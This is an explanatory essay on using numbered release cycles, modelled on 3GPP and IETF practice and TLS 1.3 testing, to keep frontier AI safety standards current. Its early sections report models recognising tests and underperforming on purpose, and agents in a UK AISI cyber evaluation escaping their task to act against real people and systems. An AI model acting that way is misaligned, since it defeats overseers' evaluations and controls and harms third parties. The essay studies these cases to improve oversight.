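# Versioned release cycles as a model for keeping AI safety standards current

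## Why do AI safety standards go out of date?

A versioned release cycle is a way of publishing technical standards in numbered editions. After a date set in advance, the standard's writers only correct mistakes in the current edition, and anything new waits for the next one. Mobile phone networks run on standards published this way, and the organizations that write the internet's technical standards have related practices. It is an open question whether this could work for AI safety, because AI models can change a good deal before a committee agrees on even a short passage of a standard.

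A standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way to build, test or manage something. A specification is a standard, or part of one, that is precise enough for an engineer to build or test against. A battery safety requirement comes close to being a specification if it states a voltage, an oven temperature and a number of hours, rather than just saying that batteries must be safe. Standards bodies are organisations in which companies, governments and independent experts negotiate, publish and revise these documents. Most cannot compel anyone to comply, so a standard usually gets its force from elsewhere, such as buyers who insist on it or a law that refers to it.

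The AI safety standards discussed here concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The term is relative, so a document about "frontier models" covers different models each year even if its text stays the same.

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from the developers' own policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a published safety policy for frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These policies, also known as safety frameworks, rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of capability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy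 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Testers find out whether a model has reached a threshold by running a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do and especially whether it could cause serious harm. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. A model with poor tools, one attempt and a short time limit may fail at a task that a patient criminal could get it to finish. Testers who want to know the most a model can do therefore give it good tools and plenty of time, and often switch off its protections.

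Those protections, called safeguards, are measures that prevent or limit harm from a model. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, describes misuse safeguards as technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Other safeguards are meant to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

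In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A standard that required this procedure of every company would contain a test, a threshold (here, meaningful help to novices) and a required safeguard. Any of these can go out of date while the others remain sound.

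### Three ways of going stale

Tests go out of date mainly through saturation, which happens when models score so high on a test that it no longer tells them apart. This happened in late 2026 to Zero Energy, one of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small and weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy was the hardest, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

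The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and it was beaten the first time it was used. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The result needs qualifying because there was a misconfiguration and because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. With the safeguards off, the test measured what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them.

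Zero Energy can still distinguish the two models by time and cost. The newer model's median solution took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, against 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The range also worked as a threshold test. AISI took the results as support for OpenAI's own view that both models had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's policy. But a standard that recorded only pass or fail would now give the same result for both models, and probably for every stronger one that follows, so its users could not tell how far beyond the threshold the next model was.

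A test can also become less useful even if no model scores near the top. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently than they do in ordinary use. If a model does worse on purpose, a low score no longer means low capability. Once a test's questions have circulated, they can also end up in the next model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

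Thresholds go out of date when a new kind of harm appears that nobody had in mind when setting them. Definitions can go out of date in the same way. US agencies have long used a definition of "cybersecurity incident" that centres on danger to information or to an information system. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), adds a separate term for what can go wrong with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own towards a goal. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator has set.

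Cybersecurity incidents and control incidents overlap, since an AI agent might break into another company's computers on its own initiative. But a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is a computer system or its information, while a control incident is defined by its source, which is the AI system. An agent could move money or operate machinery without permission and not attack any computer. If a standard from a few years ago told developers to act whenever a model caused a cybersecurity incident, it might not clearly apply to these cases. The old definition includes some breaches of company policy, so a lawyer could perhaps argue that it covers the unauthorised payment, but developers would not want to depend on that argument during an emergency.

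Safeguards go out of date when models, or the people attacking them, get better at defeating those safeguards. In August 2026, for example, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their surroundings. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing.

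AISI's precautions had most likely stayed much the same while the agents became capable enough to get past them, though one incident cannot rule out that the precautions were too loose from the beginning. Either way, a written standard that had approved the old set-up would have needed correcting within weeks, and other laboratories would have kept following it in the meantime. Misuse filters have a similar weakness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, points out that researchers keep inventing new ways to make a model break its rules. A filter that withstood every known attack when a committee approved it may therefore not withstand attacks discovered later.

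### Risks that arise before release

On 12 October 2026, AISI published a statement, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. Its central judgement was that rapid progress in AI capability had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". AISI added that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development itself. Three weeks before the statement, the Prime Minister had committed to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. AISI proposes to work out best practice with developers, which could later feed into formal technical standards, and does not want to impose requirements on them.

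AI safety standards need to apply before a model is released. Developers train models, test them and use them internally before any customer sees them, and an agent that escapes its test environment does so during that period. A standard whose first requirement took effect on release day would come too late to prevent such an escape, even if its test and thresholds were well chosen.

Other bodies have reached similar views. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, whereas the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release among ten gaps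 in the UK's arrangements. These are informed judgements rather than measurements of how far practice has fallen behind, and AISI's carries some extra weight because its own precautions had just failed.

### A fixed text and a moving technology

Changing a standard whenever the technology changes would make it harder to use, because people rely on it staying the same. An engineer needs to know in January what a tester will check in June. A buyer comparing two models needs results from the same test, run under the same conditions, and often can't count on having them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts that they negotiate with one developer at a time. It also treats an assessment as valid for only a limited time, since developers keep changing their systems afterward.

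Standards need to be stable, but they also need to stay current, and these goals conflict. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, asks that standards for protecting model weights name particular controls with measurable properties, such as encryption and network separation. It considers an instruction to "adequately protect" the weights too vague. It also warns against rigid checklists that become obsolete as threats shift. Both demands seem right, but they are hard to meet together because a more exact description of a control is easier to check but likely to become wrong sooner.

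One proposed solution is for standards to specify outcomes and leave the methods open. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of common international AI standards, recommends this so that developers can find new ways of meeting the same goal. An outcome such as "the model must not give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon" should last longer than a description of a particular filter. But checking whether a model achieves that outcome still requires a test, and tests saturate, so this approach moves the problem into the document that defines the test. That may be worth doing, since a committee could then replace the test without reopening the goal.

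Another answer is to give up on a fixed text. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that benchmarks, the sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, degrade faster than anyone can replace them. It calls for a permanent institution that keeps renewing its assessments faster than developers can game them. The nearest equivalent among standards is a living standard, which its editors revise continuously, with no numbered releases. This deals with staleness about as well as anything could, but it makes results harder to compare. If one developer took the test in March and another in June, and the editors changed it in between, the two results may not mean the same thing, and a developer who failed in June can fairly complain that the model would have passed the March version.

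Deciding when to write a standard is also difficult. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma: if they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Every standards committee faces a small version of this dilemma each time it considers finalizing a standard.

A release cycle is a compromise between a fixed standard and one that is revised continuously. A standards body publishes a release, which is a numbered and internally consistent set of specifications. Once the release is frozen, the body makes only corrections to it and adds no new functions, while work continues on the next release. Engineers, testers and buyers get a stable, numbered text they can cite, and committee members with new ideas know roughly when those ideas could take effect. The evidence dilemma remains, but a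 wrong decision does less harm when the next chance to revise it is already scheduled. *Position* likewise calls for AI standards to be released in versions, as software updates are.

This approach has some historical support. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic, whose open and iterative development outpaced OSI, a more rigid rival. The paper also cautions that speed is not enough, and that people must be able to see how a standard was developed and whether it has held up in testing.

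It is less clear how far the example of TCP/IP applies to safety. Telecom and internet standards are mostly for interoperability, the ability of products from different makers to work together, and age does limited damage to that. Two phones built to an old standard can still call each other if a network supports it, and when an engineer misreads the specification, the call fails and somebody notices. AI safety standards are meant to prevent harm. Models can keep passing an outdated one that no longer tests them properly, and there may be no sign of trouble until the harm occurs. AI safety standards also have to hold up against criminals who look for gaps and, increasingly, against models that can tell when they are being tested. In phone standards, only the security features face a similar problem, because people attack them on purpose. The record of how standards bodies repaired broken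 security features is therefore probably a better guide for AI safety than the record of how they added faster data.

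## How does a release work in mobile telephony?

The specifications for mobile phone networks come from 3GPP, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, in which seven regional standards organisations work together. Companies and government agencies send engineers to its meetings to negotiate and write the text. 3GPP is not a legal entity. As IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026) explains, 3GPP specifications have no legal standing until the partner organisations republish them as their own standards.

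3GPP sets out the rules for its own work in TR 21.900, which ETSI, its European partner, publishes as *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022). 3GPP has so many rules because manufacturers build products almost in parallel with the writing of the specifications. If delegates change a message format in June, some company may already be making chips that use the old one.

### From an idea to a protocol

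3GPP has three technical specification groups. The first deals with the radio link, and the second with services and the overall design of the system. The third deals with the core network, the central computers that route calls and data, and with how phones communicate with that network. Working groups draft the specifications. Every quarter the three groups hold plenaries, large meetings where delegates approve or reject what the working groups send them. Lipford (2026), who works on standards at FirstNet, the US authority for emergency-service communications, reports in *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety* that about 400 people took part in the radio plenary of June 2026.

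A new function often begins as a study item, a feasibility study that ends in a technical report. If the result is favourable, members can propose a work item, which authorises engineers to write or change specifications. A work item needs a defined scope, a schedule, a named manager and at least four member organisations that support it and offer to help. The four-member rule probably stops many ideas that only one company wants. Working groups may not start anything substantial until a plenary has agreed.

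The work then goes through three stages. Stage 1 describes the service from the user's point of view. Stage 2 defines the architecture, meaning which parts of the network do what and what information has to pass between them. Stage 3 specifies the protocols, the exact messages that phones and network equipment exchange, in enough detail for a programmer to implement them.

A feature for emergency crews shows how work passes from one stage to the next. Release 19 lets an out-of-range phone reach another phone through a single relay phone, and Release 20 allows up to two more relays. Lipford reports that by June 2026 engineers had finished the architecture for using these longer chains in emergency services, and that the core network groups were taking over to write the protocols.

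Test specifications, which testers use to check whether a phone conforms, come last and can lag well behind the rest. 3GPP doesn't delay a freeze for a late test. Phone makers can start without the tests because the main text already specifies what to build. In an AI safety standard, the tests would be much of the main text, so developers would have little to act on if a release froze without them.

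### Two kinds of freeze

Plenaries freeze the stages one after another. Once stage 1 is frozen, the architects know which requirements they are designing for. The stage 2 freeze then settles the architecture for the protocol writers. The whole release reaches functional freeze when delegates have defined all its new features and written them into the specifications.

A second deadline, for the machine-readable code, usually follows about three months later. Stage 3 specifications contain message definitions in ASN.1, a notation that software tools can turn directly into program code. OpenAPI files serve a similar purpose for many interfaces inside the core network. A reader can often work out what a slightly vague sentence means, but a phone that receives nine bits for an eight-bit field may misread everything after it. 3GPP's secretariat therefore applies any change to the OpenAPI files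 on a trial basis and checks the syntax before the plenary decides on it.

The rules prioritise the date over the features. If a feature is late, the plenary can drop it or move it to the next release. If it needs only a few more months, the working group can ask for an exception, which generally lasts no more than two plenary cycles. The plenary may also postpone the freeze, but this is mainly for a release that would otherwise contain little that is new. 3GPP's *Late completion*, from the current edition, adds that when delegates drop a feature, they may also have to remove the parts already written, so that no non-working fragments remain in the specifications.

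The text of a release can still change after it is frozen. According to *Releases*, 3GPP's page of release dates, readers should expect a considerable number of refinements and corrections for at least two years after a release's official end date.

### Who may change a frozen text

After a plenary has approved a specification, any member who wants to change its technical content has to submit a change request on a standard form. The form states the exact version to be changed, the reason for the change, and the consequences if the plenary refuses it. Each request covers a single topic, so that delegates can accept or reject it whole. The member also has to check whether the change would make any other specifications inconsistent and, if so, submit matching requests for those.

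Every request must carry a letter for its category, and the plenary automatically rejects any that lacks one. The letter largely determines what can happen after a freeze.

| Category | Purpose | After the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| A | Repeats in a later release a change made to an earlier one | Allowed if the original change is |
| B | Adds or removes a feature | Only to bring specifications of the same release into line |
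| C | Changes how a feature works | Same as B |
| D | Improves wording with no technical effect | Not allowed |
| F | Corrects an error or ambiguity | Only if the correction is essential, or repairs an earlier change that someone entered wrongly |

A plenary can still approve a B or C request for a frozen specification if the meeting agrees by consensus that the exception is justified.

3GPP's engineers call the test for an essential correction FASMO, short for "frequent and serious misoperation". Whoever requests the correction must show that the system mishandles a frequently occurring case because the specification contains an error or a significant ambiguity. The frequency condition makes sense for telephones. If a fault spoils one call in ten million, correcting it may do more harm than good, because some networks will adopt the correction and others won't. In AI safety, a single failure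 could be the one the standard exists to prevent, so a committee borrowing this test should still require that the misoperation be serious, but not that it be frequent.

Saturated tests are difficult to fit into these categories, because the text of a saturated test may still be correct and every laboratory may still read it the same way. Under 3GPP's categories, replacing it with a harder test would look more like a category C change (a functional modification) than a category F change (a correction), so the replacement would have to wait for the next release or win consensus for an exception. An AI standards body could define its categories differently, but it would have to do so before the first test saturated.

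### One correction, from report to new version

The rules include a hypothetical example of how a correction is applied across releases. Engineers add text to specification 23.456 in Release 13, and much later someone finds an error in it. By then the text has been carried forward into Releases 14 and 15, and perhaps further.

The person who found the error writes a category F request against Release 13 and takes it to the working group responsible for the specification. Delegates discuss it, and the author may revise it several times under the same number. The group also checks the later releases. For each one that contains the error, someone writes a separate category A request, which 3GPP calls a mirror. A mirror must have the same effect as the original request, but its wording may differ because other changes may have altered the surrounding text. The requests then go to the plenary,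 which approves, postpones or rejects them together. If it approves them, the secretariat edits the specifications and issues new versions.

Each version has a three-part number. The first part gives the release, the second goes up with every technical change, and the third with purely editorial ones. Drafts start with 0, 1 or 2. A draft becomes version 1.0.0 when its authors judge it at least 60% stable and 2.0.0 at 80%. On approval, the first part changes to the number for its release. In an example from the rules, a correction moves a Release 1999 text, whose numbers begin with 3 for historical reasons, from 3.5.0 to 3.6.0, and the matching correction moves the Release 4 text from 4.0.0 to 4.1.0. Release 4 then gains some functional changes, so the next shared correction moves the two texts to 3.7.0 and 4.4.0.

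An engineer can therefore tell from the version number alone which release a document belongs to and whether anything technical has changed. If a Release 15 specification cites another 3GPP specification without giving a version, the reference is to the latest version within Release 15, which includes corrections but not new functions from Release 16.

In the invented case, the delegates decide that the error is not serious enough to correct in Release 13. They correct Release 15, mirror the change into Release 16 and later, and leave a known mistake in the two older releases. The general rule is stricter and requires an essential correction to be made in every earlier release that is still open. Anyone can look up the decision in the public database of change requests, but a manufacturer who reads only the Release 13 text would not learn of the error. This practice would be more worrying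 for a safety standard than for a phone standard.

Even a correction that nobody disputes can take nearly four months to reach the official text if someone reports the error just after a plenary. Plenaries meet once a quarter, and the secretariat then has about three weeks to produce the new versions. AISI tightened its own testing set-up faster than that in the autumn of 2026.

### Frozen, closed and withdrawn

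A 3GPP specification can be frozen, closed or withdrawn. Delegates can still correct a frozen specification. A closed specification stays available, but nobody may correct it, even if the same fault is corrected in its successor. Delegates withdraw a specification when it is obsolete and would confuse the people who build from it, for instance because it contradicts a later one. A withdrawn version no longer belongs to the valid set.

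To withdraw a function, delegates must name the withdrawal as an objective of a work item, so nobody can slip it in among minor improvements. They also post a public notice with the decision date, invite outside comments, and remove references to the withdrawn text from other specifications. These steps protect companies whose products depend on an old function, but they also delay the removal of dangerous functions, as 3GPP found with broken ciphers.

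Releases keep changing after they are frozen. WhatTheSpec's *What SA#112 decided*, a guide to the records of the June 2026 services plenary, counts 487 change requests for Release 20, which was still open, 143 for the newly finished Release 19, 36 for Release 18 and 7 for Release 17. In this one snapshot, the number of corrections falls steeply as a release ages, perhaps partly because engineers have already found most of the errors and partly because changing text that running networks depend on is risky. The delegates noted that working groups should take care with changes to frozen releases, "especially given the existing commercial deployments".

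### Release 15, in three pieces

3GPP published the first 5G release in three parts, called the early, main and late drops. The split began in February 2017, when a group of mobile companies announced their support for a faster schedule, and in March the radio plenary agreed to one, according to UCSD Center for Wireless Communications' *3GPP Completes Initial 5G NR Specification*. Under the new plan, engineers would first complete a version of 5G that relied on an existing 4G network. Manufacturers could start building that version while work on a standalone one continued.

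| Drop | Contents | Functional freeze | Code freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5G radio that relies on a 4G network | December 2017 | March 2018 |
| Main | 5G that works without 4G | June 2018 | September 2018 |
| Late | Further ways to combine 4G and 5G, and to connect a phone to two 5G base stations | Planned for December 2018, met in March 2019 | Planned for March 2019, met in June 2019 |

The early and main drops came out on schedule. Balazs Bertenyi of the equipment maker Nokia, who chaired the radio group, told a webinar in July 2018 that the late drop would follow the main one by six months (Bertenyi, 2018, *Summary after TSG-RAN#80*). The late drop's code had to be strictly backwards compatible so that it would not disrupt phones and networks that companies were already building to the earlier drops.

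In December 2018, at a plenary in Sorrento, the radio group moved the late drop back by three months. Bertenyi (2018) explained in *RAN adjusts schedule for 2nd wave of 5G specifications* that the drop had slipped because engineers had spent the year concentrating on the stability of the specifications for the first 5G networks. Those networks would use the September 2018 versions plus selected change requests from that week's plenary, so the text still needed repairs that mattered to them three months after the code freeze.

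The plenary also made a longer-lasting change by putting a three-month gap between finishing the physical layer, which governs the radio signal, and finishing the protocols and radio requirements that depend on it. Previously, the groups specifying the upper layers had to finish their work while the physical layer was still changing. To make room for the gap, the plenary moved Release 16's completion from December 2019 to March 2020 and its code freeze from March to June 2020. 3GPP's page of dates lists the actual end of Release 16 as 3 July 2020.

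Splitting Release 15 had a fairly clear benefit. Manufacturers had a specification they could build from in December 2017, six months before the standalone version was ready, and could aim for large trials and commercial networks in 2019. The delay affected the late drop, which the companies launching those first networks did not need to wait for.

The drawbacks of splitting Release 15 into several drops are harder to measure. An attendee quoted in Land Mobile's *3GPP Release 15 final freeze delayed by three months* described sympathy in the room over the "massive work overload during R15". The physical layer of Release 16 seems to have frozen on time in December 2019, the target given for the release in Bertenyi's slides from July 2018, although TechTarget suggests that the drops probably delayed it. Only the later layers seem to have moved. The split may have contributed to that move, because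 the gap between the layers was a remedy for the kind of instability that engineers had just been through.

The late drop may not have been worth the effort. According to TechTarget, operators did not need it because a technique in Release 16 let 4G and 5G share the same radio frequencies. When the drop came out, Light Reading wrote in its headline that another set of 5G standards had just been released "but no one really cares". The 3GPP leadership seems to have learned from this, since according to planning slides on ETSI's site, the first 6G release should come as a single drop with one code freeze.

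For AI safety, the early drop is the more interesting precedent because it shows that a standards body can publish the urgent part of a release first if that part is usable by itself. A committee could perhaps publish a test for one dangerous capability before agreeing on tests for the others. It would then have to resist using the later drops for whatever was left over.

### Releases 18 and 21

Release 18 had a more ordinary history. TelecomTV's *Rel-17 a priority as F2F time proves elusive* reported that the plenaries agreed in September 2021 that full work on it could begin only after Release 17's functional freeze in March 2022. They set Release 18's freeze for December 2023, and the radio groups planned to spend 18 months on it. In December 2022 delegates extended the architecture, protocol and code deadlines by three months because, according to 3GPP, working through online meetings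 had proved difficult.

The radio groups kept their original functional dates anyway. 3GPP reported that the physical layer froze on time in September 2023 despite the slow return to meetings in person. The other radio layers followed in December, but 5G-PPP's *Summary Report from 3GPP plenaries (mainly RAN) #102* lists exceptions for unfinished work on positioning, mobility, satellite links and some radio requirements, so "on time" is slightly generous for the upper radio layers. The plan allowed 24 months from March 2022 to the code freeze, and the work took 27.

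In June 2026, 3GPP plenary meetings in Singapore set the timetable for Release 21, the first release to contain 6G specifications. Lipford gives the dates for the whole release, and Qualcomm (2026), a chip maker that takes part in 3GPP, gives the dates for the radio work.

| Milestone | Release 18, first plan | Release 18, met | Release 21, plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 (architecture) | March 2023 | June 2023 | June 2028 |
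| Radio physical layer | September 2023 | September 2023 | September 2028 |
| Other radio layers | December 2023 | December 2023, with exceptions | December 2028 |
| Stage 3 (protocols) | December 2023 | March 2024 | December 2028 |
| ASN.1 and OpenAPI code | March 2024 | June 2024 | March 2029 |

The three-month gap from Sorrento remains, between September and December 2028. Delegates have also added a checkpoint in March 2028, when 80% of the architecture should be done, which gives them three months' warning if the work is behind.

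They agreed on these dates before they agreed on what 6G would be. For more than a year, operators had wanted a decision on how to migrate from 5G, but the chair of the radio group said in June that "no decisions were possible", according to IEEE ComSoc. Vodafone warned that a good decision in September would require some hardware choices immediately. Even the work package to be approved in March 2027 will be partly a placeholder, because several radio groups will settle their share of the content three months later. An analyst quoted by IEEE ComSoc calls this deliberate, and it probably is. A fixed date pressures companies to settle their disagreements, though it doesn't help them work out which option is right.

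### Starting the next release early

3GPP starts each release before it finishes the previous one. Delegates froze the requirements for Release 18 in December 2021, three months before Release 17 reached its functional freeze. Releases can overlap because different groups handle the requirements, architecture and protocols. After handing their work to the architects, the requirements writers would have little to do until the protocols were complete, so they begin on the next release.

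Releases 20 and 21 overlap further. *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026) describes a release that will produce specifications for improvements to 5G but only studies of 6G. The requirements group finished its 6G study, with more than 200 use cases, early in 2026. In March the services plenary approved the first 6G work item for Release 21, and by June the group had written about a fifth of the requirements. It expects to finish them in March 2027, when the protocols for the 5G part of Release 20 are due to freeze, three months before that release's code freeze.

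This lets 3GPP publish more often than the length of any one project would suggest. According to its table of dates, the functional freezes of Releases 15 to 19 came between 15 and 24 months apart, still slower than the "approximately annual" pace the rules recommend. For companies that can't wait, 3GPP can mark a feature as suitable for early implementation and publish guidance on building it into products that otherwise follow an older release. The older release's specifications don't change. An AI developer could adopt a new safeguard early in much the same way.

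Overlapping releases shorten the wait for the next release, but they do little to speed up the work on any one requirement. The first 6G requirements became a formal work item in March 2026, and if the schedule holds, the code that implements them will freeze three years later.

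## How do internet bodies test a specification before calling it finished?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open organisation where engineers write the internet's protocols, has no equivalent of 3GPP's release dates. It publishes each specification separately, when its engineers judge it ready, so the schedule is hard to predict. The current version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, took more than four years and 28 drafts. But the lack of a deadline also left time to try the drafts in real products, and the engineers revised the text after some of those trials went badly.

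### From numbered draft to RFC

An IETF specification begins as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may post. The draft's name ends in a number that starts at 00 and goes up with every revision, and the draft expires if nobody revises it for six months. Under the rules in *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), which the IETF still largely follows, a draft has no formal status, and no vendor should claim to comply with one.

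If there is enough interest, a working group takes over the draft and revises it in public. Once the group thinks the text is done, it recommends publication to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, the IETF's technical management. The steering group announces a last call of at least two weeks, during which anyone may comment, and then approves the text or sends it back. An approved text becomes an RFC ("Request for Comments") with a permanent number.

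The wording of an RFC never changes after publication. Readers can report mistakes, which the IETF lists separately as errata, but a change of substance needs a new RFC with a new number. An IETF working group therefore has a stronger reason to find errors before publication than 3GPP does, because 3GPP can correct a specification after freezing it.

Working groups make decisions by "rough consensus and running code", a phrase that Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, traces to a 1992 talk by the internet engineer Dave Clark. The chair of a group judges rough consensus by whether the group has properly considered each objection and has a technical reason for going ahead anyway, not by the size of the majority. Resnick argues that five people in favour and a hundred against might still amount to rough consensus, if the group has already answered everything the hundred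 have to say. In July 2026 a working group agreed to drop an old rule of thumb that 51% was too few and 99% was better. According to minutes from the IETF (2026), one participant pointed out that even 99% of a group cannot override an unresolved, valid technical objection.

"Running code" means that working products count for more than theoretical designs. It is closer to an attitude than a rule. Sheffer and Farrel (2016) note in *Improving Awareness of Running Code* that the IETF does not require a protocol to be implemented before it becomes an RFC, and that some published protocols may never be implemented.

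### The demand for two implementations

The IETF formally requires working code later, when a published specification moves up what it calls the standards track. Bradner's rules divided the track into three levels, and Housley, Crocker and Burger's *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* merged the upper two in 2011.

| | 1996 rules | 2011 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Proposed Standard, Draft Standard, Internet Standard | Proposed Standard, Internet Standard |
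| Code needed for the first level | Usually none | Usually none |
| Code needed to move up | Two independent implementations that work together, covering every option | Two independent implementations that work together and are in widespread use |
| Features without such proof | The group must remove them | The group must remove unused features that make the protocol much harder to build |
| Evidence | A written report covering each feature | No formal report |
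| Periodic review | Yearly, for texts below the top level for two years | None |

A specification needs two implementations because an author who also writes the software knows what the text was supposed to mean, so the program may work even though the text leaves out something essential. A second team that has only the text will get stuck at the gap or fill it differently, and then the two programs won't work together. The 1996 rules required different code bases because two products built from one shared program would both contain its developers' guess.

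Housley and colleagues made the change because the vast majority of specifications never advanced past the first level. Their new rule requires more evidence from the market and less paperwork, which seems a sensible trade for a protocol that thousands of companies use every day. But the old rule required two teams to show that every option worked, while a specification can now reach the top level with a minor option that nobody has tested between two products.

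The IETF dropped its yearly review because nobody had been doing it and the IETF had seen no harm from its absence. That is a poor precedent for AI safety, where a test can saturate within months.

Sheffer and Farrel introduced a lighter way to bring code into the discussion earlier. Authors may add an "implementation status" section to a draft, listing who has implemented the specification, which version they built, how much of it they covered and how mature the product is. Working groups can then give priority to drafts that people have tried. The section is optional, nobody verifies it, and authors are supposed to remove it before publication because it would soon be out of date. Individual working groups may require more. When Sheffer and Farrel wrote, the group responsible for routing between networks still required two implementations before publication.

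The IETF is now revising the 1996 rules to make its founding documents match reality, as Salz, Schinazi and Bradner (2026) put it in *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures*. The draft by Salz and Bradner (2026), also titled *The Internet Standards Process*, would replace both earlier documents and keep the substance of the 2011 rule, which requires two independent implementations in widespread use for an Internet Standard and usually none for a Proposed Standard. Under the 1996 text, engineers were supposed to treat Proposed Standards as immature, but the new draft describes them as good enough to deploy on the internet. In July 2026 the working group was still collecting final comments, and the editors planned another draft and another last call (Salz and Bradner, 2026, *2026bis update*).

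TLS 1.3 became an RFC in August 2018 as a Proposed Standard, so the formal rules did not require anyone to test it. Researchers and browser makers tested it anyway because they wanted it to be secure and because a browser that cannot open websites loses users.

### What formal analysis found in TLS 1.3

When a browser connects to a website, it first exchanges a few messages with the website's server, known as the handshake. The two agree on a version of TLS and on encryption keys, and the server proves its identity. TLS 1.3 redesigned the handshake. Cryptographers had mostly discovered the flaws in earlier versions after publication, when they were hard to remove, so the working group encouraged cryptographers to study the drafts of TLS 1.3.

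Many of them used formal analysis, in which a researcher writes a mathematical model of the protocol and of an attacker who can read, block, alter and send messages. The researcher then, often using software, either proves that the attacker cannot achieve a stated goal or finds how the attacker could.

In 2016 Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe modelled draft 10 in a tool called Tamarin and found no attack on the draft's handshake. They then added a feature the working group was planning, which let a user's computer prove its identity after the handshake, and Tamarin found an attack. An attacker with separate connections to a user and a server could make the two connections look the same at the point where the user signed. The user's signature, meant for the connection with the attacker, would then also be valid on the attacker's connection to the server, and the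 server would take the attacker for the user. The working group confirmed the problem and fixed the design before publication.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Bruno Blanchet and Nadim Kobeissi later verified models of draft 18. Cremers and colleagues returned to analyse draft 21 and found that the two sides could sometimes disagree about whether the user had proved an identity.

A security proof covers only the situations included in its model. In 2019, after the RFC was published, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack they called Selfie. If two machines share a secret key in advance, an attacker can reflect one machine's messages back at it, so that it connects to itself instead of its partner without detecting the error. The earlier proofs missed this because their models left out the case where one machine uses the same shared key as both client and server.

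### What the browser trials found

The first practical problem was with version numbers. A browser opening a connection states the newest version of TLS it supports, and the server should answer with the newest version that both support. A server with only TLS 1.2 should therefore answer "1.2" when offered 1.3 or any later version. By mid-2016 the working group had written 15 drafts on that assumption. Then several people scanned the internet and found that over 3% of servers disconnected instead of answering, according to Sullivan's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, an account from the network company Cloudflare.

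In draft 16 the group worked around this by having browsers announce themselves as TLS 1.2 and put the real list of versions in an extension, an optional field that older servers mostly ignore. Benjamin (2016), in *Intent to Ship*, reported in October that Google's Chrome browser already worked with other implementations of draft 16, and rated the risk of incompatibility between them as low. That assessment was correct as far as anyone knows, but the drafts still failed on real networks.

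In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox turned on draft 18 of TLS 1.3 for a share of their users. Some of those users could not load any website over TLS 1.3, although the same sites loaded over TLS 1.2. The cause was middleboxes, devices such as firewalls and filters that sit between a user and a website and inspect the traffic. Many of them relied on certain fields that had been in every handshake they had carried. TLS 1.3 had removed several of those fields because they no longer served a purpose, so the devices cut the connection.

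The browser makers measured how often this happened. The table gives the share of connections or clients that failed. The Chrome figures come from its open-source project, Chromium, and the Firefox figures come from Rescorla's *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (2017) and *More compatibility measurement results* (2017).

| Trial | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 without the fix | TLS 1.3 with the fix |
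|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome beta, early 2017 | 1.7% | 7.7% (draft 18) | Not yet available |
| Chrome beta, late 2017 | 1.4% | Not reported | 1.2% |
| Firefox Beta, November to December 2017 | 1.58% | About 2.9% (draft 18) | 1.63% |
| Firefox Nightly, December 2017 | 4.85% | 5.02% (draft 22) | 4.81% |

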